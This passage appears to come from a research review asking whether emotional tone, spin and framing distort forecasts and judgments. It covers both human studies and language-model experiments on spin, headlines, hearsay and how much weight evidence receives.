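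Lu and colleagues left out the original experiment in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions. Their study therefore confirms that fearful people tend to be pessimists, but it doesn't show that a frightening text makes readers pessimistic.

Experiments that induce emotions disagree about how they affect risk-taking. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, people wrote about something that made them afraid or angry and then made choices with substantial sums of real money. The fearful group was more cautious than the angry group when choosing between lotteries, but the angry group was more cautious when the outcome depended on another person's behaviour. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced five emotions, including fear and anger, in a study of 307 students and found that the neutral group had the lowest appetite for risk.

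Those experiments measured choices, and choices are an unreliable guide to what people think is likely. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research by Alice Isen in which happy people were more optimistic about winning a lottery but much less willing to gamble, perhaps because a loss would have spoiled their mood. They also note that many people are terrified of plane crashes they know are very unlikely.

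*The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 68 samples with 9,544 participants. Fear was correlated with higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking, with an average correlation of 0.22. This modest effect varied a great deal between studies, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. The average also combines people who are anxious by temperament with people frightened during an experiment, so the effect of reading one alarming report could be smaller.

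In 2018, Skurka and colleagues reported that fear and humour in messages about climate change affected people's intentions and their sense of risk. They repeated the study in 2021 with the same materials and a similar sample, but the main effects did not reappear, according to FORRT. Humour did again raise perceived risk among people aged 18 to 21.

### Strength and weight of evidence

A reader can also overreact to an alarmed report without any change of mood, by paying too much attention to how extreme the evidence looks. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) illustrated this with a letter of recommendation in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. The warmth of the letter is the strength of the evidence, and the writer's credibility, including how well the writer knows the candidate, is its weight. They argued that people notice the warmth and give too little thought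 to the writer. As a result, people become too confident after a glowing letter from someone who barely knows the candidate, and not confident enough after a mildly favourable letter from someone who knows the candidate well.

Griffin and Tversky used the letter only to illustrate the idea. They tested it with coins, for which the right answer is known. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force that includes a draft of their paper, describes the experiment. Students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw the results of several spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers would win $20.

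Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start, so

odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. If there are five more heads than tails, the odds are about 7.6 to 1 and the probability is 88%, however many spins there were. The students gave very different answers in four such cases.

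| Heads | Tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' answers were close to the share of heads (the strength of the evidence) and barely reflected the number of spins (its weight). The students were slightly overconfident after five heads in a row and badly underconfident after 33 spins with mixed results.

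In the supplier report, words such as "nightmare" make the evidence look stronger, but its weight depends on how many deliveries the writer has seen and how well the writer understands them. A reader who behaved like Griffin and Tversky's students would react strongly to an alarmed writer who had seen two deliveries, and too weakly to a calm one who had seen two hundred.

The draft describes another habit that would make alarm too persuasive. People consider how well the evidence fits a claim but give less thought to how well it fits the alternative, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Alarm fits the claim that the next delivery will be late, so the reader raises the probability of a late delivery without asking how often the same writer is alarmed before punctual ones. A writer who is habitually alarmed would then persuade the reader as much as one who is alarmed mainly before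 late deliveries.

Griffin and Tversky also used the distinction to explain why people are sometimes underconfident. In one study, 111 students predicted public events in the following two weeks, such as a football team's results. Their average confidence was 77%, but they were right only 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted their own answers to an opinion poll later in the term. They were 81% confident and right 87% of the time. People have a lot of evidence about their own opinions, but they seem to base their confidence on how strongly they lean towards one answer.

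Researchers have replicated this work less than its influence would suggest. FORRT lists one replication, from 2015, with mixed results. It found that people's dislike of risk significantly changes conclusions about how far they depart from Bayes' rule. This is mainly a problem when participants' pay depends on their answers, because a cautious person may then report a less extreme probability than they believe.

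### Negative wording and perceived truth

Benjamin Hilbig's *Sad, Thus True* (2009) found that people were more likely to believe a statistic when it was worded negatively than positively. This suggests that a reader would be more likely to believe that four of ten deliveries were late than that six of ten were on time, although the two statements are equivalent.

This effect influences whether the reader believes the report, before they make any judgement about the next delivery. A reader who trusts gloomy reports more will give the facts in them more weight and so make gloomier forecasts. That might be reasonable if people invent good news more often than bad, as sales staff may do. But the wording of a statistic is a poor way to identify people who invent good news, since anyone can turn "six on time" into "four late".

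A more recent experiment varied emotional wording without making the claims negative. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had a language model rewrite factual claims in several styles. For example, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became a sentence about "the legendary blues guitarist". Participants made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were true, half of them about false claims. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.038). It had no clear effect on how often they accepted true ones.

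The differences appeared mainly on topics that participants said they knew well. On those topics, they accepted emotionally worded false claims more often than chance, but they also accepted 66% of the plainly worded ones, so comparing each style with chance doesn't show that emotional wording was more convincing than plain wording. For sensational wording, which most resembles the exclamation marks in the alarmed supplier report, acceptance was not reliably above chance.

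### Confidence in one's own answers

Mood seems to have a less consistent effect on how sure people are of their own answers. Lerner and Keltner's theory suggests that anger and happiness, which both come with a feeling of certainty, should raise this confidence and that fear should lower it.

Allwood, Granhag and Jonsson (2002) tried to compare happy and sad moods in *Does Mood Influence the Realism of Confidence Judgments?* Their music and film clips made half of the participants elated but failed to make the other half sad, so the study does not show how sadness affects confidence. On a memory test, participants were overconfident overall, and mood had only a marginal effect on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

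Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, found that people who had received an unexpected gift were overconfident in a later, unrelated task, while people in their ordinary mood were well calibrated. The overconfidence disappeared when the researchers asked questions that made participants identify why they were in a good mood, as the discounting effect predicts.

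## Do models judge the same facts differently when the tone changes?

Language models often judge an event differently when a writer describes it in a different tone. But the largest effects come from experiments in which some facts changed along with the tone. When researchers added an emotional remark to a question and changed nothing else, models answered about as accurately as before. Researchers measured ratings, advice or correct answers in most of these experiments, and asked models for a probability in very few.

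### Spin in cancer research

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how 22 language models respond to spin. They used 30 abstracts that made a cancer treatment sound beneficial even though the trial found no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Boutron and colleagues had written a neutral version of each abstract, of about the same length, for a 2014 study of clinicians. The models read an abstract and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

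On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for the spun abstracts than for the neutral ones. In the 2014 study, 150 clinicians read a spun abstract and another 150 read a neutral one, and the difference was 0.71 points. All 22 models showed a larger difference than the clinicians did. The clinicians' figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), but even the upper limit is well below the models' average.

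Clinicians may be harder to sway than most people. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news* reported two experiments in which spin in a news story raised participants' ratings by 1.7 and 1.8 points on a similar scale. The comparison is loose because news stories are not abstracts, but it suggests that spin affects models more like it affects people in general than like it affects clinicians.

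The models could often recognise spin. When Yun and colleagues asked them whether an abstract contained any, they were right 67% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet even the models that were right more than 80% of the time responded to spin more strongly than the clinicians did. A model can evidently identify spin when asked and still fail to allow for it when rating a treatment. Asking it to look for spin first reduced the effect. Clinicians had a milder form of the same problem, rating the spun trials as less rigorous but the treatments in them as more beneficial.

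Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the model, when the summary came from a spun abstract.

These experiments do not isolate tone, because the neutral abstracts also report different facts. In one breast-cancer trial, the spun abstract calls the treatment "as effective as" the alternative and the neutral one calls it "not more effective". But the neutral version adds the death rates in the two groups and omits that responses lasted a median of 19.0 months with the treatment and 10.8 with the alternative. In another pair, about a screening method, the spun abstract reports a favourable result for one subgroup of women, while the neutral abstract reports the unimpressive result for all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the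 method 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the neutral one, and some of that difference is an appropriate response to the weaker result.

The clinicians saw the same differences in the facts and changed their judgments much less. This suggests the models overreacted, unless the clinicians overlooked something important.

Yun and colleagues repeated the test with the same 22 models on 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine and found a smaller average shift of 1.99 points. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time, and it may have removed less of the spin than the human editors did. None of the models is newer than 2024, and later research has concentrated on detecting spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can detect when two descriptions of a trial's outcomes differ, and *Large Language Models for Supporting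 Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* tests GPT models on cancer trials. Neither measures whether spin still raises newer models' ratings of a treatment.

### Headlines

Newer models respond to the tone of headlines. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. Four Chinese models from 2026 rated each event's severity from 1 to 5. Emotional headlines raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with plain ones, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

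The emotional headlines also replaced an exact figure with an approximate one, which might itself justify a slightly different rating. But all four models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the plain ones and still rated the events as more severe, which is harder to justify. As with spin, the models detected the distortion but did not correct for it.

When Zhou and Zhang supplied the article along with its headline, the effect on severity shrank by 54% to 80%, as screening off predicts. Some of the effect remained in every model, even though the articles presumably contained everything the headline writer knew.

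A model that works only from headlines will often be given this kind of wording. Zhou and Zhang classified 63,926 headlines that three Chinese news outlets published in 2026. Depending on the outlet, between 7% and 17% used suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once. The share was 25% among health headlines.

### Patients' messages

A change of tone can alter the medical advice a model gives. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' messages to be more colourful (emotional or colloquial) or more uncertain (hesitant or anxious). Five models and a group of physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers treated the physicians' majority decision on the original message as the right answer.

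GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original messages, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Rewriting the messages in colourful language lowered its accuracy by 10 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B by 16. The medical model MedGemma-27B was less accurate to begin with but never lost more than 4 points. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse.

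Rewriting a message may change its medical information, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The models still lost between 1 and 14 points on average, across both rewrites that changed the tone and rewrites that changed or removed the patient's gender. Excluding the cases in which the physicians changed their minds makes them look steadier than they are, but the check still shows that models change their advice in cases where most physicians see no reason to.

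Changes in advice are hard to translate into changes in probability. A model might recommend a visit after an anxious message because it assigns serious illness a higher probability, or it might leave the probability unchanged and recommend the visit to reassure the patient.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring probability. The researchers told seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, about disputes posted on Reddit and asked them to predict whether other users would blame the poster. The poster's tone was neutral, apologetic or defensive. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Tone had little effect on the final verdict, but in the conversation apologetic posters got more reassurance and defensive ones got more sympathy.

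In a medical version of the test, some patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. The larger models were better at recognising which kind of patient was which, and a reader needs to know this to decide how strongly a patient's alarm counts as evidence. But these models did not reliably use it to judge how urgent the case was.

### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether wording affects how readily a model accepts a false claim. Their test, EoBench, contradicts 3,462 facts in 19 ways. For example, a model might read "The capital of France is London" and then answer whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. The model counted as persuaded only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. The researchers left out facts that a model didn't already know, and analysed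 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

Emotional appeals, formal wording, commands, appeals to authority, suppositions and the tone an adult might use with a small child all ranked as more persuasive than expected by chance. Hedged claims ("might be London"), questions, counterfactuals and reports of what somebody else believes ranked as less persuasive than expected by chance. Claims with "definitely" did not differ clearly from chance.

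Some of these differences are reasonable. A hedged claim is weaker evidence than a flat one, and a model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then answers yes may be answering within the hypothetical. The effects of tone are harder to defend. "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" contains no more evidence than the plain version. Formal wording might sometimes indicate a careful source, but that isn't enough to outweigh everything a model has read about Paris.

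The result for emotional appeals may not be due to emotion alone. One of them reads "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!" This is also a command, and commands were persuasive even without emotion.

EoBench records only answers, so it can't detect when a model becomes much less sure of Paris but still chooses it. The rankings also show which wordings persuade more often but not by how much.

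### Emotional remarks in a question

Suppose the purchasing manager writes "I'm having an awful day" before asking about the supplier. The remark is incidental to the question, so it should not affect the answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested remarks like this by adding a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests, including tests of mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. Each sentence expressed happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger. One example was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!"

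The remarks made little difference to accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the researchers tried all six emotions on four models, and 20 of the 24 changes were smaller than half a percentage point. The largest was a drop of 1.8 points, from 94.7% to 92.9%, when GPT-OSS read an angry remark. On medical exam questions, "I am extremely afraid" had much the same effect as "I am afraid". Remarks written by people worked no differently from those written by GPT-4o.

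The effects were larger on questions about social situations. The same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, so the effects can cancel out in an average. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, accuracy improved slightly, but more consistently than with any single emotion used for every question.

Paraphrasing the mathematics problems lowered accuracy by as much as 8 points, much more than adding a remark did. This may be because a paraphrase can blur a detail that the answer depends on. GPT-4o rewrote the patients' messages in full, so some of the effect there may come from the rewriting rather than the emotion.

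Sensitivity also depends on the model. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a test that adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after a factual question. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more sensitive to these sentences than a DeepSeek model of the same size.

Emotion in the text a model reads may matter more than emotion in the user's remarks. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) reports that performance on unemotional factual questions differed by up to 12–13% between neutral and happy passages. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the passages, such as how hard they are to follow.

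Average accuracy can also hide a lot of inconsistency. In *FramingQA* (2026), a test with questions on law, medicine and finance, some models had moderate accuracy but almost never answered a question correctly under every wording. Zhao and colleagues' averages could hide some inconsistency too, though probably not much on the mathematics problems, where the models were right about 95% of the time.

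### Gain and loss wording

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, restating a chance of success as the matching chance of failure changed about a third of the models' recommendations, nearly always to or from "uncertain". Only 0.6% of pairs switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" with the chance of success to "no" with the chance of failure.

Random variation explains little of this difference in judgments. Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models the same prompts several times. Their answers differed 7% of the time when the wording was the same and 34% when the wording changed.

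Zhang and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence in each recommendation from 1 to 5, which makes this one of the few studies of tone to measure verbalized confidence. Loss wording raised the models' confidence in their recommendations, which were often "no", by 0.35 points on average.

| Chance of success | Change in confidence with loss wording |
|---|---|
| 20% | +0.79 |
| 40% | +0.56 |
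| 60% | +0.19 |
| 80% | −0.14 |

When success was unlikely, loss wording emphasised the main reason to say no, and the models became more confident. When success was likely, the same wording emphasised a reason to doubt the plan, and confidence fell slightly.

The change in confidence was hard to notice in the models' explanations. Three people read 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced each one. They thought the responses to loss wording made the action seem riskier, but found no clear difference in how certain the responses sounded. A user who reads only the explanation could therefore miss the change in the confidence number.

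This study measures confidence but not forecasting, because every prompt stated the probability of success and left the models nothing to estimate. The wording was also unemotional, even when it was negative, as with a 40% chance of failure.

### Is negative tone stronger than positive tone?

These studies do not show that negative tone affects models more than positive tone. In Zhou and Zhang's experiment, emotional headlines moved severity ratings further than positive ones, but the emotional headlines also changed a number. Spin, which had the largest effect, is positive. Zhao and colleagues tested remarks expressing different emotions, and no emotion was consistently better or worse than the others.

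Comparing gain and loss wording can't settle the question either. To tell which has the larger effect, we would need a neutral wording between them, but the neutral prompts in Zhang and colleagues' study give the probability of a positive outcome, which makes them close to the gain wording.

### Are larger models steadier?

Larger models are better at resisting false claims about familiar facts. In EoBench, larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to persuade than smaller ones from the same family, but size made little difference among instruction-tuned Qwen models. Instruction tuning also made most models harder to persuade, with one clear exception in the Qwen family.

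This may not help with a supplier's delivery record. A large model probably resists the claim about London because it has learned the fact about Paris more firmly, but it has learned nothing about the supplier's next delivery.

A model's size is a poor guide to how steadily it judges new information. Gain and loss wording changed 63% of recommendations from GPT-4o-mini and 33% of those from the larger GPT-5, but only 29% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. In the study of patients' messages, MedGemma-27B's judgments changed less than GPT-4o's. In the test with cancer abstracts, a model with 13 billion parameters was one of the two most susceptible to spin, although several smaller models were tested.

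### How far do stated probabilities move?

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, measured models' probabilities directly, using questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, such as whether Russia would capture a particular Ukrainian city by a given date. Three models forecast the market price, which serves as a probability. They first received only basic market information, then the same information with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments added. The additions raised the models' probabilities of Russian capture by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average.

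When the added material raised a model's forecast of capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time, judging by later market prices. A fourth model, whose training data already included the outcomes, made this error just as often, so the material seems to be the main cause. But the choice of sources determined which facts the models received as well as the tone. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias, possibly because they described events differently or because they reported different events.

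We can compare these effects roughly by expressing each one as a share of the scale on which the models answered.

| Study | What changed | What the models gave | Average change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Spin and some facts | Likelihood of benefit, 0–10 | 34% (20% in the second test) |
| Zhou and Zhang | Emotional wording and the precision of a figure | Severity, 1–5 | 16–22% |
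| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss wording | Risk, 1–5 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss wording | Confidence in advice, 1–5 | 9% |
| Khandoga and colleagues | News and other material added | Probability | 0.5–2.4% |

The smallest effect is the only one measured on a numerical probability, but it doesn't show that probabilities are immune to tone. The models in that study saw the current market price before they answered, which gave them a good reason to stay close to it. A model that has only one supplier report to go on has no comparable anchor. The average effect also hides larger changes in individual forecasts.

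None of these experiments measured how a model's probability for an event changes when the facts stay fixed and only the writer's alarm or enthusiasm varies. Yun and colleagues asked how likely a benefit was, but their abstracts differed in content. Zhang and colleagues kept the content the same and asked for confidence, but their wording carried no emotion. These results make it plausible that an alarmed supplier report would raise a model's forecast probability of a late delivery, but they don't show whether the increase would be two percentage points or fifteen.

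## How well do models weigh the evidence itself?

Language models usually move a forecast in the right direction when they read a relevant fact. They are much less reliable at judging how far to move it, and some barely consider who supplied the fact or how many observations support it. They make these errors even when the text is calm, which makes mood contagion harder to measure. A model that answers 60% after the alarmed supplier report, when the facts alone support 43%, may have overreacted to the alarm. But it may instead have given ten deliveries too much weight, in which case it would also have answered 60% after a neutral report.

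### A lean towards good or bad outcomes

A model's forecasts can lean towards good or bad outcomes whatever the evidence. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a lean by asking about both outcomes of the same situation. In one of their 60 situations, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. They asked each model for the probability that the student passes the exam and, in a separate request, for the probability that the student does not pass. They call the two questions an inverted pair. The answers should add up to 100%, and a score called Skew measures how far they miss:

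Skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. A 20% chance of failing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which is slightly pessimistic. Over all 60 situations, though, GPT-5.4's average Skew was +10. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing the student's true chance of passing.

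Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative one. The Skew disappeared when the description stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, because every model then repeated the figure. It appears when a model has to estimate the probability itself, as when the purchasing manager asks about the next delivery.

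Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew "optimism", but it could also reflect a habit of giving high numbers. Their formula in effect adds a model's probabilities for success and failure and subtracts 100, so a model that overrates whichever outcome the question mentions also counts as optimistic. Their separate averages for six models suggest that this habit matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 50% for success and 56% for failure, so its Skew of +6 counts as optimistic even though it gave failure the higher probability. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 57% and 56%. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43% and 49%, so it gave fairly low numbers to both outcomes. None of the six averaged above 50% for success and below 50% for failure.

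Whatever the cause, the manager's estimate can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a model with a Skew of +10 answers 40% when the manager asks how likely the delivery is to be late. If asked how likely it is to be on time, the model would answer about 70%, which implies only a 30% chance of lateness. This ten-point gap is as large as the increase that a selective writer's alarm would justify.

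The lean depends heavily on how developers train a model. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. This training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points and raised the Skew of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points. The language of the question mattered much less, since Skew varied almost five times as much between models as it did across languages within one model.

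A model that gives generous probabilities may still be cautious in its advice. In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they recommended an action, from 0 to 100, and then how strongly they recommended the alternative. Six of the seven gave scores that added up to less than 100. GPT-5.4's scores added up to about 63, so it was cautious about recommending either course.

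### Moving in the right direction

One new fact can move a forecast a long way. When Cho and Koshiyama added a single favourable sentence to their descriptions, estimates rose by 13 to 15 points in the two models they tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. The sentences they print as examples add facts rather than just changing the tone. One start-up has kept several customers through more than one contract, and in the unfavourable version its expenses are growing almost as fast as its revenue. Either fact should change a reader's forecast. A rise from 50% to 64% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which is plausible for such news, but the experiment has no correct figure to compare it with.

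Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested the direction of such changes on newer models. Each item paired a photo caption with a claim about the scene. The model gave a probability for the claim, then gave it again in separate requests that added one sentence, which a person had written to make the claim more or less likely. Similarly, someone who sees wet ground might infer that it has rained, then reconsider after hearing about a water festival nearby.

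In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The average shift was 25 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 27 or 28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on how much reasoning it did.

Individual answers were less consistent. The extra sentence moved the probability the wrong way in 5% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher reasoning setting, 9% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 25% for the worst model, Xing4.0-29B. Not all of these cases are the models' mistakes. When the dataset's creators had people check it, the checkers thought about 9% of the sentences written to weaken a claim strengthened it. Random variation also contributes. When Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol the same question twice, the two answers differed by 2.3 points on average. The difference was 8 to 10 points for two small models running on a local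 computer, which is enough to hide a modest effect of tone in any single answer.

Extreme answers can also hide a response, because a probability already at 100% cannot rise. About a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were 5% or less or 95% or more. Asking for five weighted estimates made extreme answers rarer, but it also cut the average movement of the two small models' answers by about half or more.

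Models do worse when the evidence changes gradually. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models descriptions in which the evidence for an outcome grew or shrank over four steps. Depending on the model, 28% to 33% of the changes in its estimates from one step to the next went the wrong way. Each step probably changes the evidence less than one of Jhang's sentences does, so random variation can more easily reverse the change in the estimate. Even so, a model that makes this error could give a supplier with five late deliveries in ten a better forecast than one with four.

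### Who supplied the fact

Jhang also varied where the extra sentence came from. Some prompts introduced it with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 set-ups, hearsay moved the probability 2 to 9 points less than a stated fact did. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement was 25 points with a stated fact and 20 with hearsay, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 22 and 19. There was no clear difference for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

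The right discount depends on how reliable the hearsay is. Take the supplier's van, whose breakdown raised the chance of a late delivery from 43% to 75%. Suppose the van breaks down before 40% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones, which gives the breakdown its likelihood ratio of 4. Now the model learns only that someone said the van had broken down. If people say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio for the rumour is

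(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.44 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7

and the forecast should rise only to 56%. If people say it just 2% of the time when it is false, the ratio is about 3.4 and the forecast should reach 72%. An unreliable rumour should therefore lose 59% of the movement that the established fact would cause, and a reliable one only 10%.

GPT-6.1 Sol's movement shrank by about a fifth and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about a seventh. Discounts of that size would suit a fairly trustworthy speaker, but the word "someone" doesn't indicate how trustworthy the speaker is. Jhang's data don't show whether the models discounted enough, because the people who wrote the sentences recorded which way each sentence should move the probability but not how far.

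Like a hedge, hearsay should weaken a fact without reversing its effect. Yet it also made wrong-way movements more common, for example raising their share from 8% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Chance may explain part of this, because random variation can reverse a small movement more easily than a large one. But some reversals were very large. In one item about two college football players, the extra sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. Stated as fact, this cut the probability given by a Gemma 4 model from 80% to 0%, but as hearsay it raised the probability to 100%. The model may have learned that people sometimes write "someone said" to hint that they doubt a claim, but doubting a rumour is normally a reason to ignore it, not to become surer of the opposite.

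Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions along with passages that contained the right answer. The models stated higher confidence when the passage came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post or an individual, and when it was more detailed, more recent or based on an experiment. The extra confidence in reputable sources and detailed passages was misplaced, because the models answered more accurately with less reputable sources and less detailed passages. Token probabilities did not rise with the strength of the evidence as stated confidence did.

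Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the publisher's name made almost no difference to how far news articles moved small models' forecasts of real events. They put different publishers' names on the same invented, one-sided articles and gave them to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The articles moved the average forecast by 21.5 percentage points under the names of major news agencies, 21.2 under those of obscure websites and 21.4 under those of the outlets that appeared most often in the news collection. A forecaster that ignores the publisher can't give a careful agency more weight than an unknown website, or treat alarm from a sober newspaper as more informative than alarm from a routinely alarmist one.

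### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

Kim and colleagues also varied what the passages contained. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions. Confidence refers to the model's own answer, which may differ between rows.

| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation with contradictory sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
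| Right answer reached through a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| Unrelated passage | 86.1% | 70% |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |

An unrelated passage has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a model's answer or its confidence. Yet adding one lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence by six points and its accuracy by three. GPT-4o was already overconfident, so this error brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, much as the soothing tone improved the scores of the invented supplier forecasts.

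Stated confidence dropped surprisingly little, by less than a point, when the researchers added one contradictory false sentence for every two sentences of the correct explanation. GPT-4o was still right 90.5% of the time, so it could apparently tell which sentences were true. It can do this with school science, which it has already learned. A model that reads two conflicting accounts of a supplier's van has no such knowledge and should become less sure.

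The passages based on a guess or a vague memory are the closest to hedged writing. GPT-4o used the answers in them, which raised its accuracy by 15 points. Its stated confidence fell by two points and ended up close to its accuracy.

Compared with no explanation, a false one lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 8% to 2% but raised its stated confidence from 74% to 93%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly in the same test. Both models are long out of date, so these results show more about the kinds of error a model can make than about how often current models make them.

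### How many observations an estimate is worth

Griffin and Tversky's students paid too little attention to the number of coin spins they had seen, and language models often misjudge the amount of evidence as well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this with coin tosses. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is

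(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 50%, but two more heads should raise the first estimate to 67% and the second only to 52%. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a belief's content, the current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations that the prediction is worth.

To measure the weight, they gave a model some old tosses followed by m new ones, and varied the share of heads in each set. They then estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the share of heads in the old tosses (a) and in the new tosses (S). The weight is

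w = m × a / S

An ideal reasoner who has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, where 82 is the 80 tosses plus 2 for the starting assumption. The weight is then 16 × 64/16 = 64, the actual number of old tosses. If the old and new tosses influenced a model's answer equally, the weight would be 16, so the model would be treating 64 tosses as if they were 16.

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When the prompt listed 64 tosses one by one, the models treated them as worth between 20 and 53 tosses. When it gave only the totals, the range was 9 to 151. The weight also changed depending on whether the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss, although both questions should lead to the same estimate.

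| Model | Next 100 tosses: listed | Next 100 tosses: totals | Next toss: listed | Next toss: totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every figure in the table should be 64. The largest models came no closer than the smallest.

A model's current answer doesn't reveal this problem. Li and colleagues picked cases in which a list and a summary had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary.

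Errors of this size would matter to the purchasing manager. Suppose 24 of a supplier's first 64 deliveries were late, and so were the next five. If deliveries behaved like coin tosses, the estimated chance that the next one will be late should rise from 38% to 42%. A model that treats the 64 deliveries as if there were only 20 would go from 39% to 50%, and one that treats them as if there were 151 would reach only 40%. The same model could overreact to the five late deliveries or almost ignore them, depending on whether the manager pasted in the delivery log or wrote a one-line summary. Real suppliers change over time, so recent deliveries may deserve more weight than the coin-toss calculation gives them, but that weight shouldn't depend on the format of the record.

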